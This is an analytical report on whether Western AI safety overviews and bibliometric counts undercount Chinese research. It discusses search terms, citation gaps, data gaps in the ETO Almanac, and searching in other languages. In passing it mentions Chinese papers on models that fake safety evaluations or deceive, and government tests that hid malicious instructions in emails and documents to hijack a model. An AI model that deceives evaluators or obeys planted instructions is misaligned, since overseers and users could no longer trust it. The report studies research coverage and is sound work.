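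Forums such as LessWrong are unlikely to make up for these omissions, because most Chinese safety researchers work in universities and have little contact with the online community that produced much of the Western field. The host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution asked one professor, who had published extensively on AI safety, whether colleagues discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did.

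Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, which left little time to look for unfamiliar groups. According to the *Methodology*, the team also contacted people behind most of the research agendas that seemed to have produced nothing that year, in case it had missed something. The check was sensible, but it helped only groups that Arb already knew about.

Arb does know some Chinese groups. For example, it lists the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment as a cross-reference under one agenda. The method itself favors familiar names, so this preference almost certainly has some effect, but no one has measured how much.

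### Papers that don't say "AI safety"

None of Arb's arXiv search phrases ("AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability") appears in the titles of the eight papers from the podcast. *Evaluation Faking*, for instance, has "Safety Evaluation" in its subtitle, and *SafeSeek* has "Safety Circuits". Some of the abstracts may contain one of the phrases, and Arb did include research from Fudan University on self-replication, the subject of another of the eight papers.

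The *Methodology* also mentions a search for the single word "alignment". That search would find a paper on "safety alignment", but not one that refers only to "jailbreaks" or "trustworthy" models.

Western authors don't always use the search phrases either. The podcast's notes compare the Chinese papers with Western ones such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Gradient Routing*, and neither title would match. But compilers are more likely to find Western papers without the search, because they may already follow the authors.

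An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a compiler's search phrases find 40% of Western papers and 40% of Chinese ones. Names, forums and links then lead the compiler to half of the remaining Western papers but only a tenth of the remaining Chinese ones, for totals of 70% and 46%. If better search phrases found 80% of each group, the totals would rise to 90% and 82%. The gap would shrink from 24 percentage points to 8, even though the original phrases worked equally well for both groups.

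*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) cites a comparison in which different search strategies for AI research in general produced collections of very different size and composition. But eight titles chosen by a podcast host are not a representative sample, so they can't show whether Chinese authors avoid the phrase "AI safety" more often than Western authors do.

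### Do Americans cite Chinese research less?

Citations affect which papers people notice, and some compilers follow them to find more papers. The most careful study of how Americans cite Chinese research, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), is about chemistry. It began with articles published between 2000 and 2018. On average, Chinese articles received 0.94 citations from American researchers, while articles from other countries outside the United States received 1.92.

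Chinese articles were newer on average and appeared in different journals, and accounting for both differences reduced that shortfall from 48% to 24%.

The economists then turned to leading chemists, whose work they could compare more closely. They matched 6,905 articles from China with 9,287 from other countries outside the United States. The matched articles appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors, senior authors at similar career stages, and similar numbers of citations from outside the United States. Because Chinese researchers often cite one another, the economists gave less weight to citations from an author's own country.

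For each article, the study identified American papers on closely related topics and checked whether they cited it. These papers were 28% less likely to cite the Chinese articles than the others. The gap barely changed when the study also accounted for distance, American co-authors, differences between subfields, and retractions. Language doesn't explain it either, because all the articles appeared in English-language journals.

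The discount was about half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. Chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China, in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong, had no discount. Qiu and colleagues concluded that ethnic prejudice was an unlikely cause. Weak professional networks seem a better explanation, and a list of 120 familiar researchers would create the same kind of disadvantage.

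Chemistry is very different from AI safety, but a study covering all fields points in the same direction. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022. After allowing for distance and differences between cities, it found that American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese researchers were far more inclined to cite American work.

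The studies of AI are less well controlled. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined NeurIPS papers, which Chinese and American authors publish in English after the same peer review. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received only 9% of the citations from American papers.

That comparison probably exaggerates the neglect. The citations included older work from outside NeurIPS, and less of that work was Chinese. The team also had to drop all but 1,792 of the conference's 9,460 papers, because it lacked information about the authors, couldn't tell which country a multinational company's researchers worked in, or found authors from more than one region.

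Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied nearly two million AI papers in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. They found that researchers in China and the United States collaborated and cited each other less than expected from their output, and that the gap widened between 2000 and 2021. In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied about 70,000 papers on natural language processing. Differences in citations between countries remained after they accounted for subfield and where each paper appeared.

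*Whose fairness?* (2026) comes closer to AI safety, examining 692 papers on bias in AI. Of the ten countries with the most papers, China and India had the lowest median citation counts. Their papers may have been neglected, but they may also have been newer or less useful, which the medians don't account for.

### Why studies of home bias disagree

Researchers in every country tend to cite work from home more than its share of world output would predict. This tendency is called home bias. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured it by subtraction:

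home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of world publications

Chinese articles in leading English-language journals got 57.2% of their citations from within China, which gave a home bias of 42.3 percentage points. For American articles, the figures were 37.1% and 15.9 points. China had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, and its home bias had grown since 2000.

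Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They randomly shuffled the citations among 45 million publications to estimate what share would come from the same country by chance, then divided the actual share by that estimate. By this measure, China's home bias was fairly low among the five large countries they compared, and it had been falling.

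The two teams may disagree partly because one subtracts the expected share of home citations from the actual share, while the other divides the actual share by the expected share. Suppose a country is expected to get 5% of its citations from home but gets 30%. The difference is 25 points and the ratio is 6. Years later, the country publishes far more, and the shares have risen to 25% and 60%. The difference has grown to 35 points, but the ratio has fallen to 2.4. The teams also analysed different sets of papers and assigned papers to countries differently, which may also contribute to the disagreement.

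Neither measure shows whether foreigners neglect Chinese research. A high share of citations from home could mean that Chinese researchers cite each other a lot, that foreigners cite them very little, or both. Deng and colleagues also point out that a country leading a field has good reason to cite its own work. The same problem affects the finding in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) that no more than half of the citations to Chinese AI research came from abroad.

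Citation habits may also have little direct effect on some overviews. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found only about 4% of their candidate papers by following citations. For a review like theirs, the citation studies are more useful as evidence of whose work researchers tend to notice.

### Sanctions and conferences

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published submission rules that barred organisations under US sanctions. According to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, the ban effectively covered the Chinese technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned in protest, and that the China Computer Federation had called on people to disengage from the conference unless it changed the rule.

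The China Association for Science and Technology, China's largest scientific federation, accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The association also said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations (*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, 2026). On 27 March, the organisers apologised for the confusion and blamed miscommunication with their legal team, The Transmitter reported.

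This dispute came too late to explain gaps in Arb's 2025 review, but it could affect later overviews. If Chinese researchers receive less credit for NeurIPS papers, they may submit their work elsewhere. A count based on NeurIPS would then show a fall in Chinese safety research even if the total hadn't changed. arXiv searches should be less affected, because authors can post there no matter where they submit.

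Visa problems can also keep Chinese authors away from conferences, where they could meet the people who compile overviews. Their papers may still be online, though.

Getting more Chinese authors to conferences might not be enough to make their work known. Zhao and colleagues observed that Chinese researchers at machine-learning conferences often talked and ate separately from European and North American ones. They also described a prominent professor who had advised students to skip talks by Chinese authors on the grounds that the presentations would be hard to understand or of poor quality. This evidence is anecdotal.

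### Were the papers less relevant or original?

Compilers may have found some Chinese papers and decided not to list them. The host of Cognitive Revolution described the Chinese papers as near one-to-one counterparts of Western work. *DeceptionBench*, for example, resembles research by Apollo Research in London, and *Evaluation Faking* resembles Anthropic's work on models that recognise when someone is testing them. A compiler with room for one paper on each idea might reasonably choose the better-known one.

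A resemblance doesn't show who had the idea first, though, and a second team's results can be valuable even when the idea isn't new. The host thought the Chinese team behind the unpublished talk had independently arrived at almost the same method as AE Studio and Anthropic.

Arb Research expressed doubts about Chinese companies' safety efforts and the abilities of their models, but gave no opinion on the quality of Chinese academic papers.

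Figures for AI research as a whole are inconclusive too. Hung found that China had recently taken the lead in high-impact AI publications. But citations are the usual measure of impact, and many citations of Chinese papers come from within China. When Qiu and colleagues gave less weight to citations from a paper's own country across 20 scientific fields, China fell from second to fourth place in total citations.

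Arb's published file of candidate links would help separate neglect from judgement. Checking a sample of papers within Arb's scope against that file might give results like these invented ones:

| Outcome | 100 Chinese-affiliated papers | 100 other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 20 | 40 |
| Found and rejected | 15 | 30 |
| Never found | 65 | 30 |

Here, Arb found 35 Chinese papers and listed 20, and it found 70 papers from the other group and listed 40. It accepted 57% of each group, so the problem would be the search, not the reviewers' opinion of the papers. If Arb had found 70 papers from each group and still listed only 20 of the Chinese ones, the problem would be the selection stage.

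A low acceptance rate could still be fair. To check, researchers could rate a mix of listed and rejected papers without seeing the authors' names or institutions. If the rejected Chinese papers scored as well as the listed Western ones, lower quality would be a poor explanation. The chemistry study comes closest to such a test, and its results partly support both explanations. The papers' age and the journals they appeared in accounted for about half of the raw gap, but a substantial gap remained among well-matched articles.

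### Chinese surveys that compilers did notice

The list of related reviews in Arb's *Methodology* includes two large English surveys by mainly Chinese teams. They are the alignment survey led from Peking University and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, which covers language models and the agents built from them. The list also includes the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

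This is good evidence against the idea that Arb deliberately ignores Chinese work. It also shows that a Chinese team can reach Western compilers by writing in English, at least with a survey. Surveys are easier to notice than ordinary papers because they cover a whole subject and often name it in their titles. The alignment survey's title contains "AI alignment", the phrase Arb searched for.

An overview can list a survey without including the papers it discusses. The surveys' reference lists would be a convenient place to look for Chinese research, but Arb doesn't mention them among its paper sources. A reader could therefore follow Arb's link to the Peking University survey and find papers that Arb missed.

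### Who reads whom

Western writing on AI safety gets considerable attention in China. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI analysed 61 Chinese sources about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
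| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | More than 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | More than 1 million |

Most of the sources (85%) described the essays without taking a position. Specialist WeChat accounts, such as AI Era and Synced, provided some of the best coverage, and discussions on the question-and-answer site Zhihu were especially popular.

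Chinese readers didn't always get the full argument. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. One financial outlet translated nearly all of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow thought that editors had probably made most such cuts without government instructions.

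The AI Frontiers study covers prominent essays in the media, so it doesn't show how often Chinese researchers read Western technical papers. It also has no matching figures for Chinese essays in the English-language press. The NeurIPS citations allow a rough comparison in both directions. American papers made up 60% of the sample that Zhao and colleagues studied but received 34% of the citations from Chinese papers, a little over half of their proportional share. Chinese papers received only about a quarter of their proportional share of citations from American papers.

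The host of Cognitive Revolution came across a similar imbalance. He reported that a large Chinese technology company, which he didn't name, uses an AI agent to produce a daily report on the American safety debate. He also attended the launch of a new AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where the slides credited Western groups such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. His team later searched for English coverage of the launch and found none, only Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese.

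## How does the omission distort comparisons between countries?

The most detailed count of AI safety papers by country is the Research Almanac from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). For 2019 to 2024, it lists 11,829 articles (21% of the total) with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 (12%) with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Germany is third with 2,588.

Missing Chinese papers probably don't explain the whole American lead over those six years, but they could explain all of it for 2024. Two other problems are at least as serious: ETO often doesn't know which country an article came from, and people compare its figures with numbers that measure something else.

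### How ETO decides what is AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) builds the Almanac from its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds records for more than 280 million articles from five sources, including arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. One set of models identifies the articles about AI, and another model identifies which of those concern safety. ETO limited the Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract because Chinese policies had made it hard to get Chinese-language data. According to ETO, earlier versions of the corpus covered Chinese journals better, but many organisations outside China have since lost access to those journals.

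ETO defines safety broadly, including robustness, misspecification (giving a system the wrong goal), unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of judgements matched 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to label these and another 15,000 articles automatically, and trained the model on the results.

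On articles that people had labelled, the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so about 27% of the articles it picked were not about safety by ETO's definition, and it missed about 20% of the articles that were. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since 0.731 ÷ 0.798 is about 0.92. They cancel in a comparison between two countries only if the model is equally accurate for both, and ETO's documentation doesn't include separate rates by country. If 80% of the American articles but only 65% of the Chinese ones were about safety, the counts would fall to about 9,460 and 4,400, and China's output would be 47% of America's instead of 57%.

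The choice of topics also affects the ranking. *Whose fairness?* found 389 American papers on bias in AI, 79 British and only 60 Chinese, so leaving out bias would probably narrow the gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers and identified 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Counting both groups as safety research nearly triples the total.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

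ETO has published three sets of figures, in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), its 2025 post *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the current Almanac. The article counts in the first two rows below and the total in the third are estimates based on ETO's rounded figures.

| Years covered | All AI safety articles | American | Chinese-affiliated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40%, or about 12,000 | 12%, or about 3,600 |
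| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30%, or about 13,500 | 12%, or about 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21%, or 11,829 | 12%, or 6,772 |

America's share of safety research almost halved in ETO's figures, but the falls from one set to the next are too big to reflect a real change. Each set shares five of its six years with the one before, so a real change would have to come from the one year that ETO added and the one it dropped.

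As the share fell from 40% to 30%, the total rose by about 15,000 articles, but American, Chinese and European articles together rose by fewer than 6,000. ETO didn't credit the remaining increase of roughly 9,000 to any of the three. India can't account for most of it, because although its output grew very fast, ETO credits it with only 2,327 articles in all of 2019–2024. Many of the remaining articles probably had no country recorded. ETO calculates shares from all AI safety articles, including those with no known country, so each such article lowers every country's share.

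The current figures fit this explanation. The ten largest countries have 31,796 articles between them, even with joint papers counted more than once. To make up the rest of the 56,000, about 25 more countries would each have to match Japan, which is tenth with 931. It is much more likely that ETO couldn't tell where many of the articles came from. In the whole corpus, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of organisations have no country.

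The drop from 30% to 21% is different because the number of American articles also fell, by about 1,700. It should have risen, because ETO had replaced 2018 with 2024 and the current Almanac shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. So ETO must have removed articles or changed the countries assigned to them.

*Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes changes that could explain the AI safety figures. ETO built its own system for identifying authors' organisations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. It warned that some countries' counts had fallen as a result. ETO also removed Web of Science, losing about 7% of its articles, but found that the loss was fairly even across regions. It says the current Almanac builds on these changes. ETO hasn't explained the AI safety figures themselves,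 so the corrections are a likely but unconfirmed cause.

A drop in OpenAlex's affiliation data may also have contributed. Jahn's *Decrease in affiliation metadata* reports that only around 6% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had affiliations in the new version of OpenAlex released in November 2025. OpenAlex later restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). ETO also draws on four other sources, and nobody has shown how much of the problem reached the Almanac.

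### China was probably close behind by 2024

Growth within a single release is better evidence of a trend because ETO used the same method for every year. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output grew by 365%. If each country grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,130. That would put China's output at about 85% of America's in 2024, compared with 57% over all six years.

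These yearly figures are rough, because growth was probably uneven and ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be incomplete. But a six-year total is bound to understate the current position of a country whose output is growing so much faster.

### How many missing papers would close the gap?

The United States leads China by 5,057 articles over the six years. If ETO missed an average of 843 Chinese articles a year, the two countries' totals would be equal. Adding those articles would raise the world total to about 61,400 and give each country about 19% of it. The American share would fall by only two percentage points.

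Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety articles in CNKI or Wanfang, the big Chinese databases, so there is only indirect evidence on whether 843 a year is plausible. To close the gap, the missing articles would have to make up 43% of China's total AI safety output. In the study of Chinese state-funded research across all fields, 34% of publications were in Chinese. If that share applied to AI safety and ETO had missed every Chinese-language article, it would have missed about 3,500, and China would reach 87% of the American total.

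The real number could be lower, since Chinese was less common in the natural sciences and engineering, and ETO counts some Chinese articles with English abstracts. It could also be higher, because researchers without national grants may write more in Chinese. One search of CNKI found 844 journal articles on AI ethics by authors at Chinese institutions from 2015 to 2024, or about 84 a year, which is a tenth of what is needed. But the search is inconclusive because it didn't cover technical topics such as robustness.

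The United States probably published more AI safety research than China over the six years, but the estimated gap for 2024 is only about 370 articles. That gap would close if Chinese-language papers missing from ETO made up just 15% of China's output, which is quite plausible. ETO's data are therefore not enough to conclude that the United States was still ahead that year.

Searching a Chinese database to correct the count could easily overstate China's research instead. Suppose a search for *anquan* returned 6,000 AI articles that ETO lacks. Adding them all would give China 12,772 articles and put it ahead. But if only a third met ETO's definition and the rest dealt with network security or content rules, China would have 8,772 and remain well behind. About 84% of the results would have to qualify for China to catch up.

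Adding the security papers would also be unfair unless the compiler did the same for the United States. ETO keeps cybersecurity as a separate subject, so many American security papers are not in the 11,829 either. The same work could also count twice. When a paper has titles in two languages, ETO's software can't match the titles and has to rely on details such as author names or the reference list, and Chinese journal records often lack references.

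### Missing countries and misleading citations

If ETO fails to identify a paper's country at the same rate for every country, each country's share is too low but the ratios between countries are right. There is reason to doubt that the rate is the same. OpenAlex links fewer than half of its Chinese journal articles to an institution, which would lower China's count. ETO also treats any territory with its own international country code as a country, including Hong Kong, so papers from Hong Kong's universities may not appear in China's row.

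Better data now exist for preprints. COMET (2026), a project on research metadata, used a small language model to extract authors' affiliations for every paper on arXiv up to December 2025. ETO has also released its AI safety labels for use with OpenAlex. An outsider could combine the two to see how many safety papers lack a country and which countries they came from.

Citations seem to favour the United States. American articles make up 30% of the top-cited group, which ETO defines as the most cited 10% from each year, and Chinese ones make up 16%. But the United States also publishes more. Dividing each country's top-cited articles by all its articles gives a fairer comparison:

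- United States: 1,643 ÷ 11,829 = 13.9%
- China: 916 ÷ 6,772 = 13.5%

A Chinese safety article is almost as likely to be highly cited as an American one. Tsinghua University has more top-cited articles than any other organisation, with 145 compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126.

China compares less favourably on average citations, with 35.5 per article against 48.1 for American articles. Part of the difference arises because Chinese output grew much faster, so more of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. The top-cited measure avoids this problem because it compares articles from the same year.

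Neither measure shows where the citations come from. Chinese researchers cite one another a lot, which raises China's figures, while Americans cite Chinese work less than similar work from elsewhere, which lowers them. ETO would need to separate domestic from foreign citations to show which effect is larger.

### Why Concordia's total can't stand in for ETO's

Concordia AI counted around 36 Chinese papers in June 2025, far fewer than the average of 94 a month implied by ETO's total for China from 2019 to 2024. Both counts can be right, because Concordia's narrower rules exclude many papers that ETO includes, such as one on hiring bias with a single co-author in Beijing.

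Taking one country's figure from Concordia and the other's from ETO distorts the comparison. Concordia's June 2025 rate amounts to 432 Chinese papers a year. ETO's American average is 1,972, so China would appear to produce 22% as much safety research as the United States. Using ETO's figures for both countries gives 57%.

The same mistake can exaggerate China's progress. Comparing the nearly tenfold rise in Concordia's monthly figure since 2023 with ETO's 66% growth for the United States makes China's growth look much faster. But American researchers were also turning to large language models in those years, so a count of American frontier papers would presumably show rapid growth too, though nobody has published one using Concordia's rules.

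### Claims that China has no safety community

Some people on English-language forums base their arguments about Chinese AI safety on what they haven't seen. One asked for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes and of independent research groups such as METR and Epoch. The same person asked for notable Chinese scientists who had warned about the risks, company safety plans as detailed as Anthropic's, and employees who had resigned in protest. Another, writing from China, described a single group doing technical alignment work there, whose founder personally paid for everything.

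Never having heard of a group is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist if you would probably have heard of it otherwise. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that China has a certain kind of group. If you would have a 90% chance of hearing about an independent institute with an English website, never hearing of one should lower your estimate to about 9%. Your estimate should fall only to about 44% for a university group that you would have a 20% chance of hearing about.

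Most Chinese safety research comes from universities and state-backed labs, so someone looking for a Chinese equivalent of METR could miss nearly all of it. The claim that China has a single alignment group is also hard to reconcile with Concordia's first report, which includes 13 or more labs. They may differ partly because Concordia included robustness and other topics that some people wouldn't call alignment.

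Other questions on the forum list now have answers. CnAISDA, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Leading Chinese scientists have spoken publicly about the risks, and Shanghai AI Lab has a plan for managing them. The lack of public resignations is harder to interpret, because people at Chinese companies may have fewer objections or more to lose by voicing them.

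Two of the forum claims hold up better. China does seem to have far fewer independent nonprofits, and those it has are short of money. The second claim is that a smaller share of Chinese safety work concerns future superintelligence, and more of it concerns hallucinations and politically sensitive answers. Counting university papers doesn't refute that, because the claim is about what the papers study. Much of the material in the official tests and standards covers content rules and product faults, which gives the claim some support.

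### Publishing research and publishing test results

Chinese companies publish a fair amount of safety research by ETO's broad definition. Between 2019 and 2024, Tencent contributed to 162 articles, Alibaba to 125 and Baidu to 76, compared with 124 for Meta. Yet all three Chinese companies are among the nine that the research firm SemiAnalysis criticised for publishing few safety test results for their models.

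China Economic Review reported that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the companies' 857 releases, or 3.6%. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab, adds that SemiAnalysis accepted results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities if they applied to a specific version of a model. It also reports that results for 16 models appeared only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

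Nine models had results by launch. Only four of the nine documents covered how safely the model behaved, and only three reported tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Among reasoning models, 93% had no published results.

This is a serious gap in disclosure, but the 3.6% figure is easy to misread. It counts every release equally, so a company that published thorough test results for its main model and none for 19 small variants would score 5%. Neither news report gives a matching figure for American companies, so readers can't tell how much worse the Chinese ones are. The reports also don't mention whether SemiAnalysis searched in Chinese. If it relied on English documents, it could have missed some results for the same reason that overviews miss Chinese papers.

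Outside bodies, including foreign governments, also test some of these models. CAICT has done so but anonymised most of the results, as ChinAI noted. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) had reported no agent security results for GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran its own tests, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether they could hijack the model.

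A customer choosing a model can't use anonymous results, and a foreign test after release doesn't replace one before it. The companies' disclosure is therefore poor even if their private testing is better than it looks. But this finding is about companies and shouldn't count against the university groups that produce most of China's safety papers.

### Which unfavourable comparisons survive?

The strongest research finding unfavourable to China is that safety makes up a smaller share of AI research there than in the United States. Hung found that China produced about 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12%. If safety made up the same share of research in both countries, China would publish about three safety papers for every American one. In 2024 it published an estimated 0.85. Even if another third of China's safety output were in Chinese and missing from ETO,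 the figure would rise only to about 1.3.

Hung's figures cover a different year and use different data, but ETO reached the same conclusion within its own English-language corpus. On ETO's topic pages, China has 19% of articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, and the United States has 18%, but China's share of safety articles is only a little over half the American share. Part of the safety gap arises because ETO counts research on bias as safety research, and China publishes little on bias. An enormous number of papers would have to be missing to explain the rest.

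The comparison between companies also holds, because it doesn't depend on counting papers. The host of Cognitive Revolution, who went to China hoping to show that it takes safety seriously, conceded that Chinese models had weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says China's leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference partly blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left the companies with less computing power for testing.

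No Chinese company ranked in the top three in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an assessment of AI developers by outside reviewers, but the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires. Chinese companies had stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures because China has binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary standards for managing risk.

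## Is it worth searching in other languages, and how is it done?

Medical researchers have studied this question since the 1990s and found that leaving out non-English papers usually makes little difference to the estimated average effect of a treatment. Conservation researchers have found bigger differences, especially in which species and places the evidence covers. A map of AI safety research is more like the conservation work, because it lists who does what rather than averaging results.

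A Chinese-language search is worth doing for an overview that covers governance or compares countries. For an overview of technical work, a more thorough search for English papers by authors in China would probably be more useful.

### What medical researchers found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. That average can be wrong if researchers choose which language to publish in based on their results, and there is good evidence that they do. Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997), in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, compared 40 pairs of trial reports, each pair with the same first author and with one report in German and the other in English. The main result was statistically significant in 62% of the English reports and 35% of the German ones, although the trials were of similar quality.

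China shows the same pattern. *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2020) took drug trials from official registries and searched for their results in Chinese and English. Among the 470 trials with published results, 85% of the positive ones were published in English, compared with 62% of the negative ones. PubMed, a large English-language medical index, held only 22 of the 102 articles in Chinese.

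Even so, leaving out trials in other languages rarely changes a meta-analysis's average much. Morrison, Polisena and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of English-Language Restriction on Systematic Review-Based Meta-Analyses*, looked at earlier studies that had compared averages with and without these trials. None had found a major difference, though including them made the averages more precise. Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2021), in *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications*, found that using only English papers changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%), and called the restriction a viable shortcut for most medical topics. The GRADE Working Group (2021) noted that the restriction seems to have a larger effect in alternative medicine, where more studies are in other languages.

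The German health agency IQWiG tested 70 of its own reports in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* and found that excluding papers in other languages would have changed the conclusions of four. The changes came from ten studies, seven of them in Chinese, and IQWiG had rated all ten as highly biased. It now searches only for papers in English and German. But for 12 of the 13 outcomes that changed, excluding the papers left the agency with too little evidence to draw any conclusion.

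In their study of Chinese trials, Jia and colleagues identified a weakness in these reassuring results. Most of the tests began with reviews that had searched only English-language databases, so they measured the effect of dropping the few foreign-language papers in those databases but not the effect of papers missing from them.

Searching Chinese databases can change a review's conclusion. *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2015) describes two reviews of acupuncture for asthma. The review that searched only English-language databases included 12 trials with 350 patients and found no evidence of better lung function. The one that also searched Chinese databases included 22 trials with 3,058 patients and found a significant benefit.

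Reviewers also cannot simply adjust for the missing papers, because the direction of the bias varies. Physician's Weekly reported on a comparison across 147 meta-analyses in which trials in other languages showed larger effects than English ones, the opposite of what the German pairs would suggest.

### Why conservation research is more exposed

A drug trial in Chengdu usually measures roughly the same thing as one in Chicago, so either can replace the other. But ecologists study different species in different places, and a paper's language often depends on where its authors work and what they study. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, found that 35.6% of 75,513 conservation documents from 2014 were not in English.

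Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, compared English and Japanese studies within four meta-analyses. The results differed significantly by language in two. In one of these, on how abandoning rice fields affects biodiversity, the six English studies suggested an increase, but adding 25 Japanese studies reversed the result.

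The reversal came mostly from the choice of species. All 13 estimates for amphibians and fish, and 90% of those for plants, came from studies in Japanese. Once the team allowed for the type of species or landscape, the difference between the languages was no longer significant. The sample of four meta-analyses is very small because so few ecologists had combined studies in both languages. The team screened 1,504 articles to find them.

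The largest test of searching in other languages is *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021). Thirty-eight native speakers went through 419,679 papers in 16 languages, looking for studies that tested a conservation measure. They found 1,234, compared with 4,412 in English. Adding them to the English studies increased the area of the world with any evidence by 25%. The number of species with evidence rose by 32% for birds, but only 9% for mammals and 5% for amphibians. In ten of the languages, the studies tended to have weaker designs than the English ones.

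### A map isn't an average

Cohen and colleagues also compared two reviews of a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. One team included 151 studies, and the other, which searched the Chinese database CNKI, included 118. Only four studies were in both reviews, partly because the second team wanted only Chinese patients. Yet the two estimates of the test's sensitivity were 68% and 65%, and its specificity was 95% in both. A doctor could have relied on either review, but anyone who wanted to know who had studied the test would have found almost completely different sets of studies in the two.

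Suppose 90 studies in English find an average benefit of 10 points, and 10 in Chinese find an average of 8. Leaving out the Chinese studies moves the overall average from 9.8 to 10, which hardly matters. But a map of the field would lose 10% of its entries, and possibly every group that publishes in Chinese.

*What Difference Does Language Make?* (Vu, Rigg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this situation. It compares two reviews of research on climate change and outdoor workers in Asian cities, one in English and one in Vietnamese, that followed the same protocol. The English review included 18 studies and the Vietnamese review eight. The Vietnamese studies covered more kinds of weather and illness, including extreme cold, digestive problems and dengue, while the English studies had much more on migrants, women and informal workers. Someone who read only one set would have wrongly concluded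 that the topics missing from it had not been studied.

Searching only in English probably misses less in AI safety than in conservation. A frog species may live only in Japan, but researchers anywhere can test the same open model for jailbreaks. The main exception is work on China's own regulations, standards and companies.

### Setting the scope and choosing search terms

The time estimates below are rough guesses. They assume that a small team already produces an annual overview in English, has one bilingual researcher, and finds about 1,000 candidates in Chinese.

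The team should first decide which languages and affiliations to include. It needs separate lists for papers in Chinese and for English papers with an author at a Chinese institution, because a search that finds one group may miss the other. This takes about half a day.

A common mistake is to accept papers in any language but search only in English. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* examined all 123 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy. Although 108 of the reviews didn't explicitly exclude non-English studies, only 17 included any.

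Next come paired search terms. Literal translation isn't enough, so the bilingual researcher should collect the words that Chinese authors actually use. The list might begin like this:

| Topic | English term | Chinese terms | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI safety | 人工智能安全, 大模型安全 | Cybersecurity, content rules |
| Alignment | alignment | 对齐, 价值对齐 | Image processing |
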